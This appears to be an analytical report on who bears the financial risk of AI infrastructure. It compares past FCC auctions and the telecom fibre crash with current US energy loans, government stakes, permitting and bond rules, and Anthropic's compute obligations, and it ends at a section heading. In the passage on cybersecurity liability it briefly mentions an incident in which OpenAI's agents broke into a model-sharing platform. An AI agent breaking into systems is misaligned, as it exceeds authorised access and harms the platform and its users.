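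Later auctions help to separate the causes. *Small Bidders in License Auctions for Wireless Personal Communications Services* (Musick, 2005) tracks what happened to licences reserved for small companies. The table combines its figures for licences that companies returned, lost for non-payment or fought over in bankruptcy. Each licence is weighted by the amount of spectrum and the number of people covered.

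| Auction | Government instalment plan | Typical licence size (megahertz) | Share that ran into trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| C block, 1996 | Yes | 30 | 81% |
| F block, 1996–97 | Yes | 10 | 21% |
| C block re-auction, 1999 | No | 15 or 30 | None by autumn 2004 |

The record improved greatly between the first two auctions, even though both let companies pay in instalments. Most of the trouble in the F block came from NextWave and two other companies that had won C block licences and went bankrupt. By the second auction, bidders had more experience, and the smaller licences were easier to pay for. When the FCC ended instalments in 1999, it also split up many of the licences, so Musick could not attribute the improvement to the end of cheap credit alone.

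Companies can overbid without a government lender too. *Bidding into the Red*, a later model of bankruptcy after auctions, cites ITV Digital, a British broadcaster that bid aggressively for the right to show Football League matches and went bankrupt owing £178 million. Large companies can also regret a bid. Verizon argued that it should not have to pay in full for the NextWave licences it had won in 2001, but the FCC rejected that argument.

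Phone users may have lost far more from the C block than the government lost in unpaid bills. Some of the spectrum lay unused for almost a decade, and Musick cites estimates that consumers lost nearly $40 billion through higher prices and less service. He cautions that nobody can calculate this loss precisely.

### Loans for rural broadband

The Rural Utilities Service, part of the US Agriculture Department, lends to companies that bring fast internet to places where private networks would struggle to make money. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2014) counted 100 loans, worth about $2 billion, that the agency had approved since 2003. Borrowers had defaulted on 18, and the agency had cancelled another 25 before paying out any money. Borrowers had fully repaid nine and were repaying the other 48 on schedule.

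The defaulted and rescinded loans made up 54% of the dollars approved, but this is not a loss rate, because a rescinded loan costs taxpayers little beyond staff time. Excluding rescinded loans, borrowers had defaulted on 18 of 75, or 24%, and some of the 48 could still have failed later. A government-sponsored private lender told GAO that only 1% to 3% of its clients fail to carry out their projects. But that lender can turn down anyone, while the agency's purpose is to lend where business prospects are poor.

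Agency officials told GAO that borrowers usually defaulted because too few customers signed up. The lending agency had never studied what the failed loans had in common, so there is no evidence on whether borrowers took risks they would have avoided with their own money. There is better evidence that the agency screened loans poorly. USDA's inspector general (USDA OIG, 2005) identified $137 million in loans that the agency had approved on incomplete applications and $103 million that had gone to suburbs of large cities. Six of 28 pilot loans were in default by then, and the inspector general thought closer monitoring might have stopped payments to companies that were already failing.

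The loans also provide a test of whether cheaper finance leads to more building. Counties with a financed project had an average of 4.9 broadband providers in 2013, while counties where the agency had rejected or rescinded a loan had 5.1. The comparison is imperfect because the agency had turned down some applicants for proposing areas that were not rural enough, and such areas would attract providers anyway. County averages can also hide local changes. For example, the countryside around East Corinth, Vermont, had no broadband until a local company received a loan.

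### Subsidies that winners never collected

In the FCC's Rural Digital Opportunity Fund auction, companies bid for subsidies to bring broadband to rural areas, and the lowest bid for each area won. In December 2020 the FCC announced that 180 bidders had won $9.2 billion, payable over ten years, to reach 5.2 million homes and businesses. By early 2023 it had authorised only a little over $6 billion. Companies had abandoned many of the other bids, and the FCC had rejected some of the largest.

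Zheng's reasoning applies here. A company that asks for too little subsidy can build if its costs turn out to be low and walk away if they don't. The FCC generally capped the penalty for walking away at 15% of the subsidy, and a company with few assets might not be able to pay even that, so bidders had a reason to gamble. But construction costs rose sharply in 2021 and 2022, so some companies probably abandoned bids that had been sensible when they made them.

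Poor screening better explains the most prominent failures. The FCC let companies bid after a fairly short application and examined their detailed plans only if they won. LTD Broadband, a small wireless provider, won the most, $1.3 billion. In August 2022 the FCC concluded that the company could not deliver what it had promised. The FCC also rejected an $886 million bid from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, because it doubted that Starlink would reach the required speeds. Two of the five commissioners dissented when the FCC confirmed the Starlink decision in 2023.

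Some winners abandoned bids because of the government's own mistakes. In 2021 the FCC asked 197 winners to consider giving up subsidies for places that already had broadband or did not need it, including parking lots and airports. Its maps had wrongly listed these places as lacking service.

Taxpayers lost little on the rejected bids, because the FCC paid nothing until it had approved a winner's plans. The main harm was to rural households, who waited longer for a connection. In the C block, the FCC had handed over the licences before it had the money, then spent six years in court trying to get them back.

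### The fibre boom

In the late 1990s, US telecoms companies overbuilt on a much larger scale with private money. They laid more than 80 million miles of optical fibre, counting each strand separately, to carry internet traffic. Many executives and analysts repeated a claim that this traffic was doubling every hundred days. It had briefly grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that by then it was doubling roughly once a year. Better equipment was also increasing how much data each strand could carry, so companies needed fewer new strands.

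By 2001, common estimates put the share of fibre in use at about 5% or less. That figure exaggerates the waste. Digging a trench costs far more than the fibre in it, so a sensible company lays spare strands while the ground is open. But rival companies had also dug trenches along the same routes, each expecting to win a large share of the same traffic.

Shareholders, bond investors and banks provided most of the money. Equipment makers also lent customers money to buy their products. Chip makers now do something similar when they guarantee payments for AI customers. By autumn 2000 Lucent, a leading American equipment maker, had committed to lend customers as much as $8.1 billion. An equipment maker could report a sale immediately, while any loss on the loan would come later.

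The government's accounts for the C block had a similar weakness. The government recorded the winning bids in full as income when the FCC issued the licences, with an allowance for defaults that Moore thought was $4 billion to $6 billion too low. Lending to customers can make demand look stronger than it is, whether the seller is public or private.

### Who paid for the crash

In July 2002 Michael Powell, the FCC's chairman, told the Senate that the telecoms industry had lost about 500,000 jobs and $2 trillion in market value in two years, and owed nearly $1 trillion. These figures cover the whole industry, so unused fibre accounts for only part of the damage.

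Shareholders lost first, then lenders. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. A buyer later acquired 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million. WorldCom followed in July 2002, then the largest bankruptcy in US history. Its shareholders lost everything, and its bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar. WorldCom had also committed a huge accounting fraud, so not all of this loss came from overbuilding. Lucent was both a supplier and a creditor to Winstar, which owed it about $700 million when Winstar went bankrupt in 2001.

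The US government did not rescue the owners or the lenders, though it did help companies in general. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, and Congress let loss-making companies reclaim more of the tax they had paid in earlier years. Some investors may have counted on the central bank to soften a crash. But nobody had promised to repay telecoms lenders, and the companies overbuilt anyway. Optimistic forecasts, competition for market share and sellers' loans are enough to explain most of what happened. If AI companies build too many data centres, that alone will not be evidence that they expected a bailout.

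The government could let these companies fail partly because their networks, like the servers in a bankrupt data centre, could keep running under court protection. Buyers then got the fibre cheaply. The losses were also spread among shareholders, bond funds, banks and suppliers and, unlike the losses of 2008, did not threaten to bring down the banking system. A crash in AI infrastructure could follow the same course if lenders can absorb the losses.

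France responded differently. France Télécom had borrowed heavily to buy other companies and mobile licences, and by 2002 it owed nearly €70 billion. That December, the French state offered it a €9 billion loan. The state owned more than half of the company, so letting it fail would have wiped out the state's investment.

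## Which AI infrastructure risks governments now carry

Between October 2025 and October 2026, the US government lent or guaranteed about $39 billion for power plants and transmission lines, while data centres were pushing up demand for electricity. The borrowers were power companies, and none of these deals commits the government to repaying an AI developer's lenders. The government has also bought shares in a chip maker, and officials have discussed taking shares in AI developers. Some critics believe a rescue of the industry has already begun by less direct means.

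The table sorts this support by how firm it is. "Closed" means the parties have signed a binding agreement. A promise still depends on conditions or further decisions, and a proposal is a public request or suggestion. The last group comes from press reports of private talks or passing remarks.

| Stage | Support | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Shares in Intel, August 2025 | $8.9 billion |
| Closed | Guarantee for AEP Transmission's power lines in five states, October 2025 | $1.6 billion |
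| Closed | Loan to Constellation to restart a Pennsylvania reactor, November 2025 | $1 billion |
| Closed | Loans to Southern Company for Georgia and Alabama, February 2026 | $26.5 billion |
| Closed | Loan to AEP Texas for transmission, July 2026 | Up to $3.26 billion |
| Closed | Loan to NextEra to restart an Iowa reactor, September 2026 | Up to $1.9 billion |
| Closed | Loans to Alliant Energy in Iowa and Wisconsin, October 2026 | $5.1 billion |
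| Promised | Loans for parts for ten reactors, June 2026 | $17.5 billion |
| Promised | Loan for the Wyoming Intertie power project, November 2026 | Up to $2.8 billion |
| Promised | Japanese finance for a gas power plant in Ohio, February 2026 | About $33 billion |
| Promised | European Union (EU) support for "AI gigafactories" | €20 billion planned |
| Proposed | Tax credit for AI data centres, requested by OpenAI, October 2025 | Depends on use |
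| Proposed | National reserve of computing power, suggested by OpenAI's chief executive, November 2025 | None named |
| Reported | 5% government stake in OpenAI, July 2026 | $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation |
| Reported | Government stake in Nvidia, December 2026 | None named |

### Loans to power companies

In 2022, Congress gave the Energy Department $250 billion of authority for its main energy lending programme. The Biden administration used $47 billion of it, and the Trump administration had used another $56 billion by October 2026, according to the EFI Foundation. That left $147 billion, which the department must commit by 30 September 2028. The closed energy deals in the table total only $39 billion, so the $56 billion probably includes promises such as the one for reactor parts.

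The programme's recent run of deals began with the guarantee for AEP Transmission, which the law firm Bracewell (2025) describes as the first to close under President Trump. The largest deal followed in February 2026 and should save customers in Georgia and Alabama more than $7 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Largest Loan in Department History* (2026). The department's *Learn more about Loans* lists two later deals, a closed one with Alliant and a conditional one for Wyoming.

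These loans are cheap because a utility pays the Treasury's own borrowing rate plus a small margin, though it must repay in full, according to Power Magazine. Regulators are expected to pass the savings on to customers through their bills. A spokesman for AEP Texas told Latitude Media that its customers' savings come from the lower federal interest rate.

Those savings are too small to change an AI developer's plans. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes Loan to AEP Texas* (2026) puts them at $685 million over 30 years, or about $23 million a year, shared among more than a million homes and businesses. Even if one developer received all of it, the amount would be tiny compared with the $720 billion or more that the four largest technology companies expect to invest in 2026. The amount of power available probably matters more than its price. The loan will help to pay for about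 2,800 miles of lines, and a data centre cannot open without a connection, even if its owner can borrow cheaply.

If the expected data centres never arrive, the utility must still repay the loan. Its other customers would probably pay much of the cost through their bills, as Georgia Power's customers did for the Vogtle reactors, and its shareholders might pay some. The government would lose money only if the utility defaulted. If an AI developer went bankrupt, its lenders would get nothing from the loan.

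In the Pennsylvania deal, a contract with Microsoft protects the government's loan to Constellation. Constellation is restarting an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island that stopped running in 2019, and the Department of Energy's *EDF Project* lists "powering data centers" as one purpose of the restart. Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity for 20 years. If demand for AI falls, Microsoft will still owe Constellation for the power, and Constellation can use that money to repay the loan. Constellation also guaranteed the loan, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. If that is right, the government can pursue the company's other assets after a default, which it could not do when the owners of the Great Plains gas plant walked away.

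The loan probably did not cause the restart, either. Constellation launched the project in 2024, a year before the loan closed, according to *DOE loans Constellation $1B to reopen Three Mile Island* (Dabbs, 2025). The reactor still needed approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when the Department of Energy announced the loan in *Energy Department Closes Loan to Restart Nuclear Power Plant in Pennsylvania* (2025). The department made a similar loan for an Iowa plant in September, according to *Energy Department Closes $1.9 Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant* (2026).

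The promise of $17.5 billion for reactor parts involves more risk. It would fund up to five loans, each for a two-reactor project, under terms the Department of Energy (2026) published in June. Westinghouse and a utility or energy company would jointly own each project, and each owner would put in $500 million before drawing any federal money. If there were five equal loans, each would be $3.5 billion, and the owners would bear the first $1 billion of losses on $4.5 billion of spending, or 22%.

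The loans would pay only for the components that take longest to make, which Westinghouse would help buy at a fixed price. If a partner then abandoned its reactor, the government would have a claim on parts of little use except in another reactor of the same design. Officials might prefer to lend the owners more to finish the plant, as they did at Vogtle.

### Public money from Japan and Europe

In September 2025 Japan agreed in a signed memorandum to provide $550 billion for projects in the United States as part of a tariff deal. President Trump announced one of the first projects in February 2026, a 9.2-gigawatt gas power plant near Portsmouth, Ohio. SB Energy, which is to run the plant, plans a large data centre campus there. SB Energy's parent company, SoftBank, is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

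Under the memorandum, the US president chooses the projects and Japanese state institutions provide or insure the finance. Japan can refuse to fund a project, but the United States may then raise its tariffs. The two countries share the proceeds equally until Japan has received an agreed sum, after which the United States takes 90%. This arrangement invites moral hazard because Japan bears most of the loss on projects the United States chooses.

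The Ohio plant is also more closely tied to AI than an ordinary utility's power lines are. If the campus failed to attract enough business, the Japanese institutions would have financed a power plant without its main customer, but they would not have to repay the campus's lenders.

The European Commission wants up to five AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Under rules the Commission proposed in July 2025, the EU would pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating countries would at least match that. Private investors would supply the rest, and the public partners would receive computing time in return for their contributions. The EU's contribution resembles a tax credit more than a guarantee, because it does not depend on whether the site fails.

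### The government as a shareholder

The US government held shares in 41 companies in December 2026, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The exact number is uncertain. No agency publishes a list, according to Ehsan's *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (2026), but the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026) tracks the deals and their terms. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 deals involving shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later). The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that they are worth about $30 billion, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), a Chinese report on the Journal's findings. Many of the companies, including mining firms and one seeking Venezuelan oil, have little to do with AI.

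Intel is the most important case for AI infrastructure, and its deal did not begin as a rescue the company wanted. Congress had set aside grants for chip makers that were not supposed to require any shares in return. Primack (2026) reports in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* that the administration used those grants as leverage. According to documents prepared for Intel's board and made public by a shareholder lawsuit, a government lawyer warned Intel not to think of the matter as a negotiation. Existing shareholders gave up almost a tenth of the company for money they had largely expected anyway.

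But the deal may protect Intel in future. The board documents also mention "having a friend in this administration" and how that could help Intel find customers. If officials steer business towards a company the government partly owns, they support its revenue without signing a guarantee. The government also has a lot to lose if the company fails, as France did with France Télécom. The Intel stake cost $8.9 billion, rose to $61 billion and was worth about $41 billion in late October 2026.

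The US government has not taken a stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. President Trump has mused about one in public, and unnamed officials told the news site Semafor that people should take his comments seriously. Nvidia has little need for the money, but a stake could give the government a reason to keep demand for chips high. It would also expose the government indirectly to the risks of Nvidia's customers, since Nvidia guarantees some of their payments.

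OpenAI executives suggested giving the US government 5% of the company, according to a Financial Times report (described in Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). The talks were at an early stage in July 2026. They might extend to other developers, and a deal might require an act of Congress. If OpenAI gave the shares away, taxpayers would have no money at risk. But officials would then help to regulate the company, and perhaps one day decide whether to save it, knowing that their decisions would affect the value of the government's shares. That conflict may outlast the current administration, because progressive Democrats are already considering how they would use such holdings (Mueller, 2026, *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*).

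### The "backstop" remark and the denials

The idea of guaranteeing an AI developer's own debts became a public controversy on 5 November 2025. At a Wall Street Journal conference, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help pay for its data centres. She spoke of a federal "backstop" or guarantee, which would lower the cost of financing and let OpenAI borrow a larger share of a project's cost.

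Economic theory predicts that a guarantee will lead lenders to finance a larger share of a project, which frees the owners' money for other projects. If lenders financed 80% of a $1 billion data centre instead of 60%, the owners' stake would fall from $400 million to $200 million. They could use the other $200 million to start a second project.

Friar withdrew the remark within hours. She wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that her choice of word had "muddied the point". She said she meant that the private sector and the government both had a role in building industrial capacity.

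Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a longer denial on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He suggested that governments could build and own AI infrastructure and keep the profits, buy large amounts of computing power for their own use, or create a national reserve of it. He made one exception, saying that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. OpenAI had also asked the White House in October to offer grants, loans or guarantees to manufacturers that supply the industry. This doesn't contradict his denial, which was about OpenAI's data centres, but the company did favour public guarantees elsewhere in its supply chain.

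Some of Altman's alternatives could protect investors more than a guarantee would. For example, a long-term contract to buy a data centre's computing power at full cost would protect its owners as well as its lenders. If the government built and owned the data centre, private investors would have no money in the project, and taxpayers would bear all the risk.

Altman also addressed his earlier remark, in an interview, that the government would probably end up as AI's insurer of last resort. He wrote that he had meant catastrophes, such as a criminal using AI for a huge cyberattack, not empty data centres, and that the government should not write insurance policies for AI companies. Even so, a developer that expects the state to deal with catastrophes might have less reason to prevent them.

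David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, responded on the same day as Altman's post, writing that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the United States had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. He doubted that anyone had really been asking for a bailout, and said that the administration did want to make permitting and power generation easier.

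### What happens if every developer struggles at once

Sacks's argument works well for a company that fails on its own. Rivals could hire its staff, serve its customers and buy its computers, so the public would have little reason to pay its debts. It works less well if a fall in demand or a credit squeeze hits all the developers together.

Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of failing over some period. If their failures are unrelated, all five will fail about once in 100,000 such periods. Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a slump in which each developer has an 80% chance of failing, and that each has about a 6% chance of failing in normal times. Each developer's overall chance of failing is still 10%, but the chance that all five fail, leaving no rival to take over, rises to 1.6%, about 1,600 times higher than before.

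The real companies are unlikely to fail so completely, because Google and Meta also earn money from advertising, but they are exposed to the same slump. According to the Open Markets Institute, six of the eight largest US companies by market value in March 2026 either built large AI models or supplied companies that did. In a slump, these companies might still have the money to buy a failed rival's computers, but they would have less use for them.

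A shared slump would also make a rescue easier to justify. The institute finds that governments usually defend bailouts by arguing that a company is too important to lose and that it deserves help, often as the innocent victim of an outside shock. Developers could more easily claim to be such victims if they all failed together, because a developer that fails alone looks badly run.

Weeks after ruling out a bailout, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that "we can't afford to go backwards". The two statements are compatible, since the first was about one company and the second about the entire build-out. But together they describe the conditions in which companies have the most reason to take the same risks as each other.

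The government could still protect the economy without protecting AI companies, much as it did after the telecom crash. The Open Markets Institute argues that the failure of technology companies would not spread through the financial system as bank failures do, and it favours other measures to deal with the effects of a crash. An AI crash could do more damage through share prices than the telecom crash did, since US stock markets are now worth over 210% of annual national output, compared with 150% at the dot-com peak. That would put more pressure on officials to act, but it would not oblige them to repay a developer's lenders.

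### The argument that a rescue has already begun

Some critics argue that the government is already bailing out the AI industry. They rely on the legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as loan guarantees and share purchases, and covert ones, which help companies through lower taxes, looser rules or protection from competition. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, published in The Nation (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, November 2026), applies this idea to an infrastructure permitting bill. Scherer also wrote the Open Markets Institute's study of bailouts, so the two works are not independent.

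The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, and the House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December. President Trump signed it into law on 3 December, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). Opponents of a project now have 150 days to challenge a federal environmental review in court, down from up to six years, and only those who commented on the review at the time can sue. A court that finds a mistake can send the review back for correction but can no longer halt the project. Federal agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026).

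The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) called the bill a "backdoor bailout" that would speed up data centre construction in return for "token" protection for electricity customers. Raskin (2026), writing with Kristina Karlsson in *Comments from the Editors*, also argued that the AI bailout begins with this bill. The worry extends beyond the left. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, the conservative columnist Horowitz (2026) wrote that Washington is drifting towards treating AI as too big to fail, with Republicans in the lead.

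BAAJA does not fit the usual meaning of a bailout well. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer acknowledge that nothing in its text makes taxpayers rescue AI companies. Faster permits are most useful to a company healthy enough to build, and they do not help a developer whose data centre stands empty. The law may therefore lead to more building, but it does not directly protect owners if that building turns out to be a mistake. It could increase moral hazard indirectly by helping the industry grow until its failure would seem intolerable.

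A change to the rules for data centre bonds is more closely connected to risk taking. In a securitisation, a sponsor turns future income, such as the rent from data centres, into bonds that it sells to investors. After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required sponsors to keep at least 5% of the risk, so that they would lose money if they sold bad debt. In August 2026, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, agreed that certain data centre bonds fall outside this rule. *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that a major group of these deals can also omit disclosures and investor protections required for similar bonds.

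On a $1 billion bond issue, a sponsor that had to keep $50 million of the risk may now be able to sell all of it. *Data centre securitisation* (Stan, 2026) reports that lawyers expect sponsors to hold less equity as a result, although the staff letter has no legal force. The change came as Nvidia and Wall Street firms were launching a $500 billion effort to finance AI, according to *SEC exemption clears path for more data-center asset-backed bonds* (Almazora, 2026). Taxpayers do not guarantee these bonds. If the bonds fail, investors will lose money, but the sponsor that chose the projects may lose little, which creates moral hazard between private parties. Whether the public eventually becomes involved could depend on who owns the bonds, because losses spread among many funds would be easier for a government to ignore than losses concentrated in banks.

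On 12 November 2026 the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents, which it presented as an update to ageing rules. This measure has received less attention than others, though it is the most relevant to safety. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue that it would shield AI developers from damages after events such as the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Unlike faster permits, a limit on liability helps a company only after harm has occurred. If agencies adopt one, developers will have less financial reason to prevent such incidents.

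### The case for calling it industrial policy

Supporters see most of these measures as ordinary help for infrastructure the country needs anyway. Transmission lines carry power to homes and factories as well as data centres, and the line projects in Texas will also serve oil and gas producers. Wind and solar farms depend on new lines even more than other plants, because the best sites are often far from cities. According to Blum's *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (2026), that is why the renewable energy industry joined fossil fuel companies in backing BAAJA, while most environmental groups opposed it. Evergreen Action, a climate group that supported the bill, denied in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) that the bill favoured data centres at all.

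That denial goes too far, because Blum considers power the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure, and a law that speeds up power projects is bound to help data centres. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejects both the claim that the bill does nothing for the industry and the claim that it is an unqualified gift.

BAAJA also shifts some costs towards data centres by directing federal regulators to make large ones pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports figures from a Senate sponsor's office, based on a consultancy's estimate, that data centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under the previous policy. The result will depend on the rules that regulators write. If a data centre has to pay only once it opens, other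 customers could still bear the cost of lines built for sites that never open.

The industrial policy argument is strongest for the loans to utilities, which officials agreed in advance, on commercial assets, with borrowers who were not in trouble. It is weaker for Intel, where the government now has a large shareholding to protect. In a rescue, unlike in any of the closed deals, officials would ease a struggling company's repayments, lend it more than they had promised or buy computing power they did not need. Public opinion might make that difficult, since 71% of Americans in a Heatmap poll said they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42% a year earlier.

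## Who loses first if AI revenue falls short

If customers spent less on AI than developers expect, shareholders, suppliers and private lenders would bear most of the losses. The US government would bear few of them because most of its recent lending goes to power companies. The order of losses depends on each firm's capital structure, which is its mix of shares, debt and debt-like commitments. Shareholders normally lose first, but a company that has guaranteed another firm's debt can end up covering the lender's loss.

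The table gives one example of each of the four kinds of firm involved.

| Kind of firm | Example | Cash, shares and debt | Long-term commitments | Order of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-rich technology company | Nvidia, July 2026 | $56.6 billion of cash and securities; $25 billion of bonds issued in one quarter | $422 billion, plus up to $108.5 billion of guarantees | Shareholders, then lenders |
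| AI developer | Anthropic, autumn 2026 | About $81 billion from new shares; $6.2 billion of loans from Amazon | $900.9 billion | Shareholders, then suppliers and lenders |
| Data centre owner or cloud specialist | Company that leases chips to Anthropic | About $35 billion of debt | Repayment of that debt | Owners, junior lenders, guarantor, senior lenders |
| Utility | AEP Texas | Federal loan of up to $3.26 billion | About 2,800 miles of power lines | Customers, then shareholders, then lenders |

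Developers and data centre owners would feel a shortfall in AI revenue first. Nvidia could absorb a bad year, since it earned $59.7 billion in the three months to July 2026, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. Utilities are also fairly safe, because regulators usually let them recover their costs from customers.

### A developer's fixed bills

Anthropic's spending commitments can last much longer than its customers' commitments to it. About 80% of its $16.28 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's obligations to suppliers and landlords run as far as 2045, and *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes,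 2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from October 2026.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that pace Anthropic would take in $68 billion in a year, and these obligations would use up all of it before the company paid its staff. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which means the bills rise to about $117 billion a year after the first twelve months. Revenue would have to rise by more than 70% from its current pace to cover that.

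Some of the $900.9 billion is more binding than the rest. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver. It can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them. Its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, is much easier to leave because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Some recent spending is even more flexible. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third because of $5 billion of short-term computing, which it could presumably stop renting fairly soon.

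If revenue falls short, Anthropic could be unable to draw on some of its reserve funding when it needs the money most. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on request, but it can defer the part that depends on revenue targets. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion more, in instalments that depend on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes on, so Anthropic would take on new bills as it received the money. Amazon can also recover part of its $6.2 billion of loans by withholding money it owes Anthropic, a protection that other creditors may lack.

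Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company planned around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile so that it could still pay its bills if demand fell short. Even if Anthropic has kept to this rule, there would be roughly a one in ten chance of growth below the level it planned for. Other developers would probably be short of money then, so Anthropic would find it harder to pass unwanted capacity to a rival.

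### Why a long lease acts like debt

A developer that rents a data centre for 20 years promises fixed payments that it must make even if its own customers leave. At an interest rate of 7%, rent of $1 billion a year for 20 years is worth about $10.6 billion today, so signing the lease creates much the same burden as borrowing $10.6 billion to buy the building. Companies generally leave a lease off their balance sheets until it begins. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Moody's, a credit rating agency, had counted $662 billion of data centre leases that had not yet begun at large technology companies including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

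Under US law, a bankrupt tenant can abandon a lease, and the landlord of a building can then claim no more than three years of future rent. This limit does not apply to loans or to leases of equipment such as chips. In the example, the landlord could claim at most $3 billion and might recover only part of it. The landlord's lenders therefore depend heavily on finding another tenant, which is one reason they ask for a guarantee from someone else.

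Landlords often hold each project in its own special-purpose vehicle. If the tenant stops paying, the vehicle's lenders can take its building or chips but usually have no claim on the company that set it up. This protects that company's other businesses but makes the lenders' safety depend almost entirely on one tenant and one set of assets.

### What used chips are worth

Chips are weaker collateral than buildings because they become obsolete within a few years. Suppose a cloud company buys chips for $100 million, borrows $80 million and repays $16 million a year. If the chips lose 30% of their value each year, they are always worth at least slightly more than the company still owes. If they lose 40% each year, they are worth $36 million after two years, when the company still owes $48 million.

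Lenders cannot easily predict chip rental rates. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that most rental deals are private and that used chips have no good reference price. Private credit and private equity firms made most of the first large loans to specialist cloud companies. Most banks still know little about the market, so they look for a tenant or guarantor with an investment-grade rating, which means a low estimated risk of default.

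A tenant's default could also reduce the value of the collateral. If one developer fails because demand for AI has fallen, other companies will need fewer chips too, so the lender will be selling into a weak market. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst, Rolfes, who calls the use of chips as collateral "just crazy" but acknowledges that aging chips still earn revenue. Such a loan can be sensible if the borrower repays it quickly, while the chips are still earning money. It is riskier when the loan outlasts the chips' useful life or the lender relies on selling them.

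### From Anthropic's rent to its lenders

The deal that supplies Anthropic with Google's AI chips shows where these risks end up. A special-purpose vehicle bought the chips and leases them to Anthropic, and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone marketed the debt to other lenders. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported plan for about $6 billion of A1 notes, $25 billion of A2 notes and $4.5 billion of B notes. The notes are a type of bond, and the A notes rank ahead of the B notes for repayment. Capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* says the vehicle now has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

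In normal times, Anthropic pays rent to the vehicle, which uses it to repay the lenders. Suppose Anthropic defaults soon after the lease begins, when the vehicle owes $35.5 billion, and the chips sell for $15 billion. The vehicle's owners first lose any money they put in. That leaves the lenders $20.5 billion short. The holders of the B notes lose all of their $4.5 billion. Broadcom's guarantee covers the other $16 billion, so the holders of the A notes lose nothing. Without the guarantee, they would lose just over half their money.

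This example assumes that the guarantee covers the whole shortfall on the A notes, up to its limit. It also assumes that Broadcom can pay, which is less certain because another agreement exposes it to Anthropic too. Broadcom leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), so it in effect lends Anthropic the money for the rent.

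The notes carry 9% interest a year, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic deferred $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion. At the 13% rate for notes issued during a breach of the agreement, it would owe $1.90 billion. The notes let Anthropic use chips before it has the revenue to pay for them, but it ends up owing more if that revenue arrives late or never arrives.

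### Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's campus

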